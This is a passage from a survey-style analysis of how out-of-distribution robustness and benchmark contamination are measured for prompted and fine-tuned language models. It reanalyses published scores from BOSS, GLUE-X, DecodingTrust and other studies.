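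Other detectors have also failed. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained small models on test data and applied a detector that looks for unusually uniform answers. The detector did no better than chance in most conditions, because the models had learned from the data without memorising it word for word. *DVD* (2026) reports that common detectors also miss reworded versions of test questions. Searching a corpus for exact matches also misses these, and *BenchMarker* (2026) found it less accurate than a web search with language models judging the results. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detectors on their seven NLI test sets and got mostly inconclusive results.

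A negative result is particularly hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that it can mean a clean benchmark or a test too weak to find anything. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test items the model has seen. Let $e$ be the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. To detect contamination 80% of the time with a 5% rate of false alarms, the number of items needed is roughly

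$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

If $e$ is 0.5, detecting that a model has seen 10% of a benchmark takes about 2,500 items. RTE's development set has 277, enough to detect contamination reliably only if the model has seen about 30% of it. This is a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable when the required number of items was small.

### What a two-point drop could mean

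Step 5 compares the scores. Suppose an instruction-tuned model scores 95 on sentiment dataset A and 93 on sentiment dataset B. At least three training histories could produce these scores.

| What the model learned from | What the 93 is | Expected score on new examples from B's source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples from A, and a leaked copy of B's test set | An inflated score | 85 |
| The training splits of both A and B | A second ID score | 93 |
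| Labelled examples from A only | A real OOD score | 93 |

The 85 in the top row is an assumption. If the model gets 85% of unseen examples right and every memorised example right, it has to have memorised a share $m$ of the test set:

$$0.85(1-m) + m = 0.93 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 0.53$$

A model that memorised about half of B would therefore look as robust as one that transfers almost perfectly. If the model trained on both datasets, the two-point drop only shows that B is slightly harder, and says nothing about a third source. Only if it learned from A alone is the drop a measure of transfer. (It may also have learned to judge sentiment from neither, in which case both scores are OOD.)

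The same pattern was much easier to interpret for a fine-tuned model. T5-large did about as well on IMDb as on Amazon, and Yuan and colleagues knew which labelled reviews they had fine-tuned it on. Transfer was therefore the obvious explanation, though T5's pretraining leaves some doubt even here.

Neither the target drop nor effective robustness can be calculated for a model that may have been trained on both datasets.

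### Three positions on what counts as out-of-distribution

Yang and colleagues describe the definition of OOD generalization for large language models as "still under-explored", because developers don't disclose the pretraining data. Even for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, Boglioni and colleagues couldn't establish whether the data contained their test sets, because searching so much text was harder than they had expected. If a complete search showed that a model had learned from five sentiment datasets, someone would still have to decide how different a sixth must be to count as OOD.

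Yuan and colleagues take the strictest view. They call it "still ambiguous which datasets are indeed OOD" to large models, and accept only a shift over time as confirmed, which requires test data released after the model's training data was collected. This is the best protection against leaked test items, but newer text may differ little from the text a model was trained on. For example, when Koh and colleagues tested a BERT model on Amazon reviews written later than those in its training data, its performance hardly dropped.

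Gupta and colleagues are more permissive. They consider Mistral-7B a fair subject for OOD tests because, according to its release information, its instruction data leaves out the standard collections of language tasks. But they tested the base version, which has no instruction tuning, so the relevant data is the pretraining data, which they don't discuss. The model's accuracy was also similarly low on the supposed ID and OOD tests, whereas a model with a true in-distribution dataset would probably do better on that dataset.

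*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) makes a different argument. It counts ANLI as OOD because people wrote it to defeat models, though it accepts that contamination can't be ruled out. ANLI's adversarial design is a good reason to expect it to be difficult, but difficulty doesn't make a dataset OOD. If a model had trained on ANLI's own training split, the test set would be just as adversarial but no longer OOD.

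Yuan and colleagues' position is the easiest of these to defend for claims about memorisation. The original procedure had a known source to measure the shift from, and none of these positions supplies one.

### Specialised models with known training data

The procedure may still be valid for models that researchers fine-tune themselves. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2023 that many applications don't need the broad skills of a general-purpose model, and that a moderately sized model fine-tuned for one task still worked better for them. The comparison with general-purpose models has changed since then, but people still build specialised models. Meditron3 and Meerkat, for example, are fine-tuned on public sets of medical exam questions. Researchers also still fine-tune classifiers for offensive language, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* uses fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models as a reference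 for its large models.

The reply is strongest for models like BERT. Its developers pretrained it on Wikipedia and books, without labelled tasks. Its pretraining data probably included many of SQuAD's passages, but it learned to answer the questions from whatever dataset a researcher later fine-tuned it on.

Fine-tuning lets researchers choose the data for only the last stage of a newer model's training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-32B on only 128 examples from MNLI. So few examples can't have taught the model most of what it knows about entailment, so MNLI is its ID dataset mostly in name. Scoring such a model on the OOD datasets before and after fine-tuning would at least show how much the fine-tuning data changed its performance, though part of any improvement may come from learning to answer in the right format.

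## Results of prompted models on the older test sets

In 2023, several groups kept the older test sets but prompted large models instead of fine-tuning small ones. The models they tested, from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4, are now far behind the best, so the scores are out of date. But the difficulties in interpreting those scores also apply to newer models.

### BOSS without fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues gave the BOSS tasks to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Each prompt contained an instruction and the text to label. In a second condition, the prompt also contained demonstrations from the ID dataset. The table shows the two stronger models' scores with demonstrations next to the scores of the fine-tuned small models. Each OOD figure is the average over a task's three OOD datasets.

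| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | davinci-003, ID | davinci-003, OOD | gpt-3.5-turbo, ID | gpt-3.5-turbo, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 68.1 | 49.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
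| Extractive question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 55.1 |

The fine-tuned models did better on every ID dataset, but the prompted models had higher OOD averages on four of the five tasks. The contrast was greatest without demonstrations. On DynaSent, text-davinci-003 scored 70.09 and the fine-tuned model scored 47.38, while on Few-NERD, text-davinci-003 scored 38.96 and the fine-tuned model scored 79.89.

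These figures come from the June 2023 preprint. In the abstract of the October 2023 final version, Yuan and colleagues still recommend fine-tuned models for ID data and prompted ones for OOD data. Whether prompting does better on OOD data depends on the model. With demonstrations, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on nine of the fifteen OOD datasets, while gpt-3.5-turbo did so on seven and LLaMA-7B on three.

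text-davinci-003's lead in question answering comes entirely from SearchQA, where it scored 69.55 and the fine-tuned model scored 37.47. On the other two datasets, the fine-tuned model was slightly better on average (57.5 against 56.2). SearchQA's questions come from an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a large model may be able to answer many of them without using the passage, which has little to do with transferring a reading skill from SQuAD.

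Some of text-davinci-003's remaining lead is probably due to model size. Its lead falls from 14.7 points to 4.9 on ANLI and from 6.4 to 0.1 on AdvQA when it is compared with the fine-tuned T5-3B instead of T5-large.

On SemEval, text-davinci-003 scored 19 points higher than a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so a developer who had to label tweets and had only product reviews to train on could reasonably have chosen it. Its smaller drop from Amazon to SemEval doesn't show that it is robust to that shift, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text it learned to judge sentiment from.

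### When a score reflects a single repeated answer

T0-3B, which probably answered "toxic" almost every time, appears to gain 70 points by moving from Civil Comments to AdvCivil.

The preprint doesn't give the share of toxic comments in either dataset, but LLaMA-7B's scores allow a check. If one model always answers "toxic" and another always answers "benign", their scores add up to 100, because exactly one of them is right about each comment. The scores of T0-3B and LLaMA-7B with demonstrations add up to nearly 100 on all four toxicity datasets.

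| Test set | T0-3B | LLaMA-7B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 10.60 | 89.70 | 100.3 |
| AdvCivil | 80.92 | 20.17 | 101.1 |
| Implicit Hate | 38.48 | 63.62 | 102.1 |
| ToxiGen | 44.15 | 59.68 | 103.8 |

Two models that can do the task should add up to much more. On AdvCivil, for instance, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo add up to 146.5.

Yuan and colleagues write in the preprint that they balanced the labels in the toxicity datasets, which is evidence against this. A constant answer would score 50% on a balanced test, and T0-3B would have done much worse than that, getting nine out of ten Civil Comments wrong. This is unlikely, so they probably balanced only the training data.

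LLaMA-7B's 89.70 is the only score from the three large models that beats the fine-tuned model on an in-distribution dataset, apparently because LLaMA-7B hardly ever answered "toxic".

The same problem affects a more impressive result. On AdvCivil, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 80.56 with demonstrations and the fine-tuned model 50.67, a lead of 30 points. But always answering "toxic" would also score about 80. If 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil is toxic, a model's scores on the two sets ($C$ and $A$) together give the share of toxic comments it labels correctly ($t$) and the share of benign ones ($b$), assuming that $t$ and $b$ are the same in both:

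$$t = \frac{0.9A - 0.2C}{0.7} \qquad b = \frac{0.8C - 0.1A}{0.7}$$

| Model | $C$ | $A$ | Toxic comments correct | Benign comments correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 88.6 | 50.7 | 40% | 94% | 67% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 62% | 80% | 71% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 60.2 | 80.6 | 86% | 57% | 72% |

Counting both kinds of comment equally reduces the 30-point lead to about 5 points, or to about 2 with the other pair of fine-tuned scores that the preprint gives for these datasets. The estimate is rough, since the attack program edited AdvCivil's comments to make them harder and the true shares probably differ between the two datasets. Still, most of the lead could come from gpt-3.5-turbo's greater tendency to answer "toxic".

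Without demonstrations, LLaMA-7B scored 68.18 on ContractNLI, the highest score of any model in the comparison, but 32.81 on MNLI, which is no better than guessing. With demonstrations, its ContractNLI score fell to 19.30. A model that can't do NLI on short everyday sentences is unlikely to understand legal contracts, so neither ContractNLI score is a valid measure of robustness.

### Demonstrations as the source domain

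A prompted model has no fine-tuning set, so Calderon and colleagues treat the domain of its demonstrations as the source domain. A shift occurs when the demonstrations come from one domain, such as book reviews, and the test example comes from another, such as airline reviews. This definition makes it possible to calculate source and target drops for a prompted model.

The BOSS results can be scored the same way for ten OOD datasets, on which Yuan and colleagues also tried demonstrations from the target's training split. The target drop is the score with those demonstrations minus the score with ID demonstrations. It averages 1.1 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, 0.0 for LLaMA-7B and −1.0 for text-davinci-003, so the source of the demonstrations made little difference on average.

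Demonstrations did help with the format. ID demonstrations, which came from Few-NERD, raised text-davinci-003's entity recognition score by 9.6 points on that dataset and by an average of 10.1 points on the three OOD datasets. If the model had been learning the peculiarities of Few-NERD from them, its score should have risen most on Few-NERD.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that demonstrations don't help small models, but their evidence is doubtful. T5-3B's scores with and without demonstrations are identical to two decimal places on all twelve datasets for sentiment, toxicity and NLI. Either the demonstrations had no effect on any answer, or someone copied one row of results into the other.

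Calderon and colleagues tested nine large language models with four demonstrations per prompt. Because calls to commercial models were expensive, they used only three domains and 600 examples per task. They compared these models with the fine-tuned model that did best on the source domain's development data. The last three tasks in the table are text generation tasks, scored by how closely the output matches a reference text.

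| Task | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, other domains | Best fine-tuned, same domain | Best fine-tuned, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 91.7 |
| NLI | 87.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 51.0 | 47.9 | 74.4 | 47.2 |
| Question answering | 71.0 | 71.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Question generation | 76.0 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Summarization | 64.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
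| Title generation | 58.0 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |

GPT-4's drop was below one point on five of the seven tasks. Calderon and colleagues write that prompted models "often surpass" fine-tuned ones across domains, and GPT-4 did so on three tasks. One of these leads, 0.7 points on aspect-based sentiment, could easily be due to chance with so few examples.

In Calderon and colleagues' cross-domain sentiment results, some of the smaller open models outscored every fine-tuned model. Llama 2 70B scored 93.9 and two others scored above 92, while the best fine-tuned model scored 91.7. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless say in the text that the fine-tuned models outperformed all the models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both within and across domains.

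The aspect-based sentiment results show why a small drop isn't enough to recommend a model. GPT-4 lost 3.1 points and the fine-tuned model lost 27.2, but their scores ended up almost equal because the fine-tuned model had started 23 points higher on its own domain. That lead may have come from learning the annotators' rules about which words count as a product feature, which would help less on a dataset with different products and annotators. Fine-tuning was still the better choice for anyone with labelled data from the right domain, but without such data there was no strong reason to prefer either model.

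Calderon and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to weaker "anchoring" to the source domain, since four demonstrations don't change a model's weights. A limiting case shows how much this could explain. Suppose a model ignores its demonstrations completely. Its score on a target domain is then the same whichever domain they come from, so $ST = TT$ and

$$TD = TT - ST = 0 \qquad SD = IDD + TD = IDD$$

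This model has an average drop of zero even if it does the task badly, and differences in difficulty between domains explain all the variation in its source drops ($R^2 = 1$). The prompted models came close to this on the two sentiment tasks, with an average $R^2$ of 0.94 for ordinary sentiment and 0.99 for aspect-based sentiment, compared with 0.34 and 0.27 for fine-tuned models. A small drop between demonstration domains therefore shows mainly that the choice of demonstrations hardly matters. This design doesn't test whether the model can cope with text unlike its training data.

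The reference point also affects which model looks more robust. On ordinary sentiment, the worst source drop was 11.0 points for GPT-4 and 9.6 for the fine-tuned model. The worst target drop was 2.0 points for GPT-4 and 10.2 for the fine-tuned model. Most of GPT-4's apparent loss came from moving to a harder domain.

Instruction tuning seems to make models depend less on their demonstrations. With four demonstrations, Mistral-7B scored 83.8 on sentiment within a domain and 80.9 across domains. NeuralChat, a further-tuned version of the same model, scored 92.4 on both. Its extra tuning data may have included sentiment examples from several domains, in which case the other domains were not new to it.

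### The same OpenAI models on GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples for each GLUE-X task. The prompts included one in-distribution demonstration for each label.

ELECTRA-large and the two prompted models look similar when their performance drops are put on a common scale. The appendix that reports the results makes ELECTRA-large appear to lose almost twice as much, with a drop of 21.87 against about 11.5, because of two mistakes. It gives the prompted models' drops in points but ELECTRA-large's as a percentage of its ID score. It also gives ELECTRA-large's OOD average as 69.68, although its eight task scores average 74.68, close to the 74.62 in the main results.

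| Model | ID | OOD | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 76.5 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 15.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 78.4 | 66.9 | 11.5 | 14.7% |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 16.3% |

ELECTRA-large scored about 8 points higher OOD than gpt-3.5-turbo, though an incorrect average had made the gap look like 3. The best prompted score falls between two much smaller fine-tuned models, BERT-large (65.8) and ELECTRA-base (67.8). Yang and colleagues advise caution with these results because they couldn't rule out contamination and prompting is so different from fine-tuning.

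BOSS and GLUE-X tested the same OpenAI models but got very different results. In BOSS, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on nine of fifteen OOD datasets. In GLUE-X, it didn't beat ELECTRA-large on any of the eight tasks, and gpt-3.5-turbo beat ELECTRA-large only on sentiment, by less than a point.

The results differ partly because GLUE-X compared the prompted models with ELECTRA-large, the best of 19 fine-tuned models, and partly because the prompts differed. The choice of datasets probably matters too. BOSS's datasets were selected in a way that favours any model whose weaknesses differ from T5-large's, and most of the scores that the prompted models were compared with came from T5-large. GLUE-X's datasets weren't selected against ELECTRA-large, so its comparison is fairer in this respect. Even in 2023, therefore, it wasn't true in general that these prompted models were better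 out of distribution.

### Mistral-7B and small edits

Gupta and colleagues added a prompted model to their audit of 101 splits, most of which they had tested with fine-tuned models. They chose the base version of Mistral-7B because it outperformed Llama-2-7B in a preliminary comparison, both with no demonstrations and with eight.

Mistral-7B scored below 70% on the usual NLI tests and below 85 F1 on the usual reading comprehension tests. Both results were below the 85 points the audit required before running challenge sets. Gupta and colleagues ran the challenge sets anyway, and the model failed most of the NLI ones.

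Flan-T5-11B was also prompted on contrast sets. To make a contrast set, experts edit an existing test item slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes, and group the versions together. The score, called consistency, is the share of groups in which the model gets every version right. Flan-T5-11B's consistency was well below its score on the original items, even though it had been trained on all but one of the datasets. Prompting it to write out its reasoning first didn't raise consistency on any dataset.

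Some of this gap follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors spread at random, would get all four examples in a group right only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on shortcuts. The result is more useful for comparing models. Flan-T5-11B was more consistent on average than two newer models, Llama-2-13B-chat and Tülu-2-13B, possibly because it was trained on these tasks.

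### What has changed since 2023

The clearest comparison with a current model is on NLI. The 2026 scores come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* and are for Grok 4.7 on 400 items per task.

| Model | Year of test | How it was used | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 2023 | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 89.4 | 36.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2023 | Prompted with MNLI demonstrations | 71.2 | 50.9 |
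| Grok 4.7 | 2026 | Prompted | 71.8 | 77.9 |

Every fine-tuned model in the 2023 audit did poorly on ANLI, but the best prompted models now do much better. Scores on MNLI have hardly improved, and a small fine-tuned model from the earlier period still does far better than the prompted models. Grok 4.7 gets more than a quarter of MNLI wrong, probably because of the dataset's labels more than weak language understanding, since it does better on ANLI, which is harder. Crowdworkers had to decide where "neutral" ends and "contradiction" begins, and T5-large could learn how they decided from 393,000 training examples. The high scores of large models on newly written NLI pairs fit this explanation, although those pairs are also easier.

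HANS and PAWS were still hard for some open models in 2025, when OLMo2-32B scored below 70% on both in experiments by Boglioni and colleagues. OLMo2-32B is much weaker than Grok 4.7, so these results are a poor guide to how the best models of 2026 would score.

Researchers have continued to apply the older ID and OOD labels to newer models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two OOD datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. For one of them it uses only 300 reviews, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, enough to hide a modest drop. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends BOSS for testing large language models and keeps its division into ID and OOD datasets. For a model that nobody fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, that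 division describes how Yuan and colleagues trained T5 rather than how the model itself was trained.

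## Other ways to define a shift for large models

Without a known ID set, researchers need another reference point for a model's score. They have used the original wording of a text, the model's training cutoff date, a dataset on which they fine-tune the model themselves, and publicly searchable training text. Only fine-tuning restores the comparison used in the older benchmarks.

### Rewriting sentences in a rarer style

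In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for several kinds of trustworthiness, including OOD robustness. They judged existing datasets unsuitable because they couldn't see the models' training data to check which writing styles it included. Instead, they rewrote the 872 film-review sentences from SST-2's development set in styles they expected to be rare. The original sentences stand in for ID data and the rewritten ones for OOD data.

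Two of the rewrites change individual words. One adds misspellings and extra spaces, and the other swaps in Shakespearean words, such as "doth" for "do". The remaining four use a paraphrasing program to turn each sentence into the style of a tweet, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. Tweets are meant as a milder shift because the web is full of them. In its strict setting, the program always chose the most probable next word, which kept the paraphrase closer to the original meaning. In its loose setting, it sometimes chose a less probable word, which brought the paraphrase closer to the target style.

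| Style | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 87.4 | 93.8 |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| Tweet, strict / loose | 82.0 / 81.0 | 90.4 / 90.6 |
| Shakespeare, strict / loose | 80.1 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 83.1 |
| Bible, strict / loose | 71.0 / 63.1 | 84.5 / 83.1 |
| Romantic poetry, strict / loose | 68.6 / 69.3 | 86.0 / 85.8 |

These accuracies were measured without demonstrations in the prompt. Both models did worse on the supposedly rarer styles, and GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy than GPT-4 on every one. But the rarity of these styles is an assumption. The Bible and Shakespeare's plays are widely copied online, so both models were probably trained on a great deal of each. Their training data can't have included much modern film criticism in either style, however.

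An advantage of this design over pairing two datasets is that each rewritten sentence has the same topic as its original. The label for both also comes from the same annotators, so differences in labelling rules can't explain a drop in score. However, the design is more vulnerable to contamination. SST-2 is an old public dataset, and if a model had memorised some of the original sentences with their labels, rewriting them would lower its score even if the new style were no harder.

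### Whether a rewrite keeps its label

The comparison is fair only if a rewritten sentence still expresses the opinion that the annotators judged. The appendix of *DecodingTrust* that describes these tests reports no check of this, and two of its examples suggest that rewriting can obscure or change the opinion. In one review, the humor "did n't quite engage this adult". The loose biblical version reads "the quench not yet engaged this adult", which makes it unclear what failed to engage whom. Another review, as printed, reads "You wo n't not like roger". The poetic version reads "Ye won't like roger", which reverses the judgement unless the original is a misprint.

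A short calculation shows how much such damage could matter. Suppose the program reverses the sentiment of a share $q$ of the sentences, and a model with accuracy $a$ on the originals judges the rewritten sentences equally well by their new meaning. Scored against the old labels, its accuracy is

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

For GPT-4 on the loose biblical sentences, this gives the observed 83.1% when $q$ is about 0.13, so reversals in about one sentence in eight would explain GPT-4's entire drop, but not GPT-3.5's. With the same $q$, GPT-3.5's accuracy would fall from 88.7% to 78.9%, but it fell to 63.1%. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so GPT-3.5 really was less robust than GPT-4 here, even if the sizes of both drops are unreliable.

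The experiments with demonstrations support the same conclusion. The researchers put eight labelled examples in the prompt, either original SST-2 sentences or sentences in the style of the test set, and repeated this with three sets of examples. If the style of the demonstrations is treated as the source domain, as in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, the results give a source drop and a target drop for each loosely rewritten style.

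| Style | GPT-3.5, source drop | GPT-3.5, target drop | GPT-4, source drop | GPT-4, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 7.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Shakespeare | 23.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| Bible | 25.7 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| Romantic poetry | 18.4 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 1.2 |

Demonstrations in the matching style raised GPT-3.5's score by more than six points on the three rarer styles and GPT-4's by about one. Most of each drop from the source sentences remained, so the rewritten sentences seem to be harder to label whichever examples the model sees first. The style itself may be difficult, or the rewriting program may have garbled the opinion. Eight demonstrations also teach a model very little, so fine-tuning on thousands of film reviews in a biblical style might recover much more of the loss.

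### Automatic edits to existing test sets

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*. They used TextFlint, a toolkit that *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes as having more than 80 automatic edits for 12 tasks. They used 66 of these edits to test text-davinci-003 on 21 datasets (about 116,000 test items) and compared it with fine-tuned models. They ran each test with three prompts and reported the average.

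The prompted model, text-davinci-003, wasn't consistently more or less robust than the fine-tuned ones. On SQuAD, adding a distracting sentence to the passage lowered its F1 score from 88.2 to 70.8 with one demonstration in the prompt. The same edit lowered BERT's score from 87.1 to 32.5 and DeBERTa's from 93.7 to 46.4. On MNLI, adding a sentence lowered text-davinci-003's score from 64.3% to 34.0% without demonstrations, while DeBERTa's fell only from 91.6% to 71.7%.

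The paper's headline figure for NLI is a drop in average performance of "up to 35.74%", meaning percentage points (73.66 minus 37.92). Its tables contain larger drops. For example, one edit to SNLI lowered the score from 97.8% to 49.5%.

Several of the low NLI scores look like the result of the model repeating one answer. Without demonstrations, text-davinci-003 scored 34.0% and 34.3% on the two sections of MNLI after the added sentence, and 34.1% on SNLI. Always giving the same answer would score about a third, since the three labels are roughly equally common. On SNLI, the scores from the three prompts also had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, although they had differed by several points on the original items. The added sentence may have led the model to choose one label, such as "neutral", almost every time. That would be a serious failure, but the scores would be weak evidence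 of how well the model understands the rest of the pair.

Other edits change the correct answer on purpose. One swaps a word for its antonym, which changes the correct label of every item from "entailment" to "contradiction". When every item has the same correct label, a model can score well just by favouring that label, so the original and edited scores have to be read together. A model that gives the same answer before and after the edit can get at most one version of each item right, so its two scores add up to at most 100.

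| Model | Dataset | Before the swap | After the swap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, one demonstration | MNLI | 98.2 | 4.4 | 102.5 |
| text-davinci-003, no demonstrations | MNLI | 70.1 | 79.0 | 149.1 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | MNLI | 92.5 | 78.9 | 171.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | MRPC | 82.6 | 0.0 | 82.6 |
| text-davinci-003, no demonstrations | MRPC | 75.1 | 54.2 | 129.3 |

The older text-davinci-001 answered "entailment" almost regardless of the antonym. BERT did no better on the paraphrase dataset MRPC, where it apparently treated any two sentences with nearly the same words as equivalent. Chen and colleagues conclude that on MNLI the prompted models were much more robust to the antonym swap than the fine-tuned ones. But text-davinci-003 and DeBERTa scored practically the same after the swap, and DeBERTa's drop was larger only because it started 22 points higher.

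An antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction, either. "Some of the guests were old" and "some of the guests were young" can both be true. Any toolkit that assigns new labels by rule will make some errors of this kind, and they can be common. Gupta and colleagues checked attack programs and found that some had changed the correct label in about 40% of cases. Having people label a sample of a few hundred edited items would be a cheap safeguard.

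### Datasets released after the training data

Another approach is to test a model on data released after its training data ends. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose training text reportedly extended to 2021. They rejected GLUE-X because the model might have been trained on all of GLUE, and instead chose two datasets released in 2022. Flipkart is a set of product reviews, and DDXPlus asks the model to pick one of 50 diagnoses from a patient's answers to a doctor's questions.

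| Model | Flipkart (F1) | DDXPlus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| Flan-T5-L | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| DeBERTa-L, fine-tuned on NLI | 60.6 | 4.5 |

ChatGPT had the highest score on both test sets, tied on Flipkart with a model of 435 million parameters. But the test sets have only 331 reviews and 100 medical cases, because ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

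A more basic problem is that the study has no ID score, so we can't calculate a drop in performance. A score of 20.2 on DDXPlus could mean that ChatGPT generalizes badly to new medical text or that choosing among 50 diagnoses is hard for any model. Comparing ChatGPT with other models doesn't show which explanation is right, since the other models may be worse at diagnosis. Wang and colleagues suggest adding data from before 2021 as a comparison, which would help if the older and newer items were equally difficult.

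They call the datasets "out-of-example", meaning that the test items weren't in the training data, but concede that product reviews and medical questions are so common online that the datasets may not be OOD for ChatGPT. Even the claim that the items weren't in the training data depends on when people wrote the text, because a dataset released in 2022 can contain reviews that had been on a shop's website for years.

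### Questions about later events

*DecodingTrust* also tests a shift by date, using multiple-choice questions from RealTime QA, which draws on weekly news quizzes. It treats the 855 questions from 2020 as ID and the 263 from January to March 2023 as OOD, because GPT-4's knowledge mostly ended in September 2021.

A good model should answer the old questions and decline to answer the new ones, so accuracy alone isn't enough. The researchers report three figures, which are related as follows:

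$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{accuracy on the questions answered}$$

The last column of the table, the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, follows from the other figures.

| Model | Questions from | Refused | Correct among those answered | Correct overall | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2020 | 15.9% | 87.3% | 73.5% | 10.6% |
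| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 35.7% | 69.2% | 44.5% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2020 | 14.7% | 90.8% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 7.2% |

GPT-4 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions in both years, while GPT-3.5 gave nearly twice as many wrong answers on the newer questions. GPT-4 still looks far less robust by accuracy, which fell 57 points, compared with 29 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's whole drop comes from declining to answer, which is what the researchers wanted it to do.

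With "I don't know" as an added option, GPT-4 answered only 1.5% of the 2023 questions wrongly. But on the 2020 questions, it refused to answer 36.7%, and its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 60.8%. GPT-3.5 gained little from the option on the 2023 questions and made more errors on the 2020 ones.

In a further experiment, the prompt contained five demonstrations. GPT-4's accuracy on the 2020 questions rose from 77.4% to 84.4% with demonstrations from RealTime QA itself and to 85.1% with general-knowledge questions, but fell to 74.7% with demonstrations about machine learning. Both gains again came only from refusing fewer questions, although they look like better generalization. GPT-4's accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly in both cases, from 90.8% to 89.5% and 88.2%.

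GPT-4 still answered about 53 of the 2023 questions correctly, although it supposedly couldn't know the answers. Many of these questions don't need recent knowledge. One asks when Beyoncé won her first Grammy, and another asks which festival India celebrates in early March. The options can also reveal the answer. A question from January 2023 asks which former pope "was laid to rest this week", and a model trained up to 2021 could answer it by elimination because the other three popes listed had died long before.

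The larger difficulty is that a question about a later event tests whether a model has a particular fact, while most OOD benchmarks try to test whether it can apply a skill to unfamiliar text. Better generalization would not let a model work out who won an election held after its training ended. A person who had gone a year without news would fail too, even if they read well. A model should decline to answer when it lacks the facts, but not when the text merely has an unusual style or topic, because it then has everything it needs to answer.

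A test of the skill on new text has to include the facts in the input. Reading comprehension on a new article and NLI on new sentences both do this. Large models got nearly all of the newly written NLI pairs in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* right, while GPT-4 scored 20% on the news questions, although both tests define the shift by date. Part of the difference is that the models tested on the pairs were much better, but even they couldn't have recalled events that their training data didn't cover.

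### Accuracy and refusal in reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to newer models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It compared instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step, using either fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger model. RealTime QA questions from 2023 counted as known to all the models, and questions from August to December 2025 as unknown. This time the models had to write the exact answer, with no options to choose from.

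| Training | Accuracy, 2023 questions | Accuracy, 2025 questions | Refused, 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned baseline | 6.3% | 5.2% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4% | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | Near zero | Near zero | 77.4% |

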